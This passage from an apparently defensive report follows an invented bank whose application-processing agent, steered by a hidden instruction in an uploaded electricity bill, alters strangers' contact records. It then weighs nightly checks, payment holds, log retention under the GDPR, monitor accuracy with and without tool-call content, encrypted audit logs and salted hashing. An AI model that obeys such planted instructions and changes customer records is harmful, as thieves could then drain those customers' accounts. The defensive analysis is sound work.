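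In 44 days the invented bank handles 88,000 applications. At three bad changes a day, the agent would alter 132 customers' records. Restoring their phone numbers would be easy, but most of the money would be gone, because a thief needs only about an hour to empty an account. If the bank ran the fixed rule every night, it would find each day's changes to strangers' records by the next morning, which is still too late to stop a quick thief. The bank could also hold large payments for 24 hours after any change of contact details. This would give the nightly check time to work, but it would annoy customers who had just changed their number and needed to make a large payment.

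### Personal data in the log

A complete log contains a lot of personal data, including home addresses, passport details and the old phone numbers of people who never applied for anything. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. Anyone who stole the log would also have a list of customers and their contact details.

Deleting the content early makes attacks harder to investigate. If the bank kept the extracted text for 30 days and discovered an attack 44 days after it began, it would have lost the text from the first two weeks. Removing the content from monitoring also makes detection less accurate. Zavrak's main detector had an AUROC of 0.917 with the content of tool calls and responses, but 0.640 with little more than the tool names and the length of each response.

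Encryption can reduce the conflict. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every entry and lets the operator disclose one event at a time, so an auditor investigating the stranger's record need not see anyone else's. Kodathala's design also allows erasure by clearing an entry's encrypted content but keeping the row, which leaves the hash chain unbroken.

Hashes that the bank keeps after erasure can still reveal the erased data. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possible values, few enough for a computer to hash them all and find the match. The log service should therefore mix a secret random value into each piece of personal data before hashing it, and delete that value when it erases the data.

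The bank can avoid some of the duplication by storing only the electricity bill's hash and a reference to the file, provided it keeps the file with the KYC records. It still needs to store the extracted text, because a later version of the document reader might produce different words. If staff use a language model to search that text, the hidden instruction will reach another model, so the search tool should have no write access to customer records.
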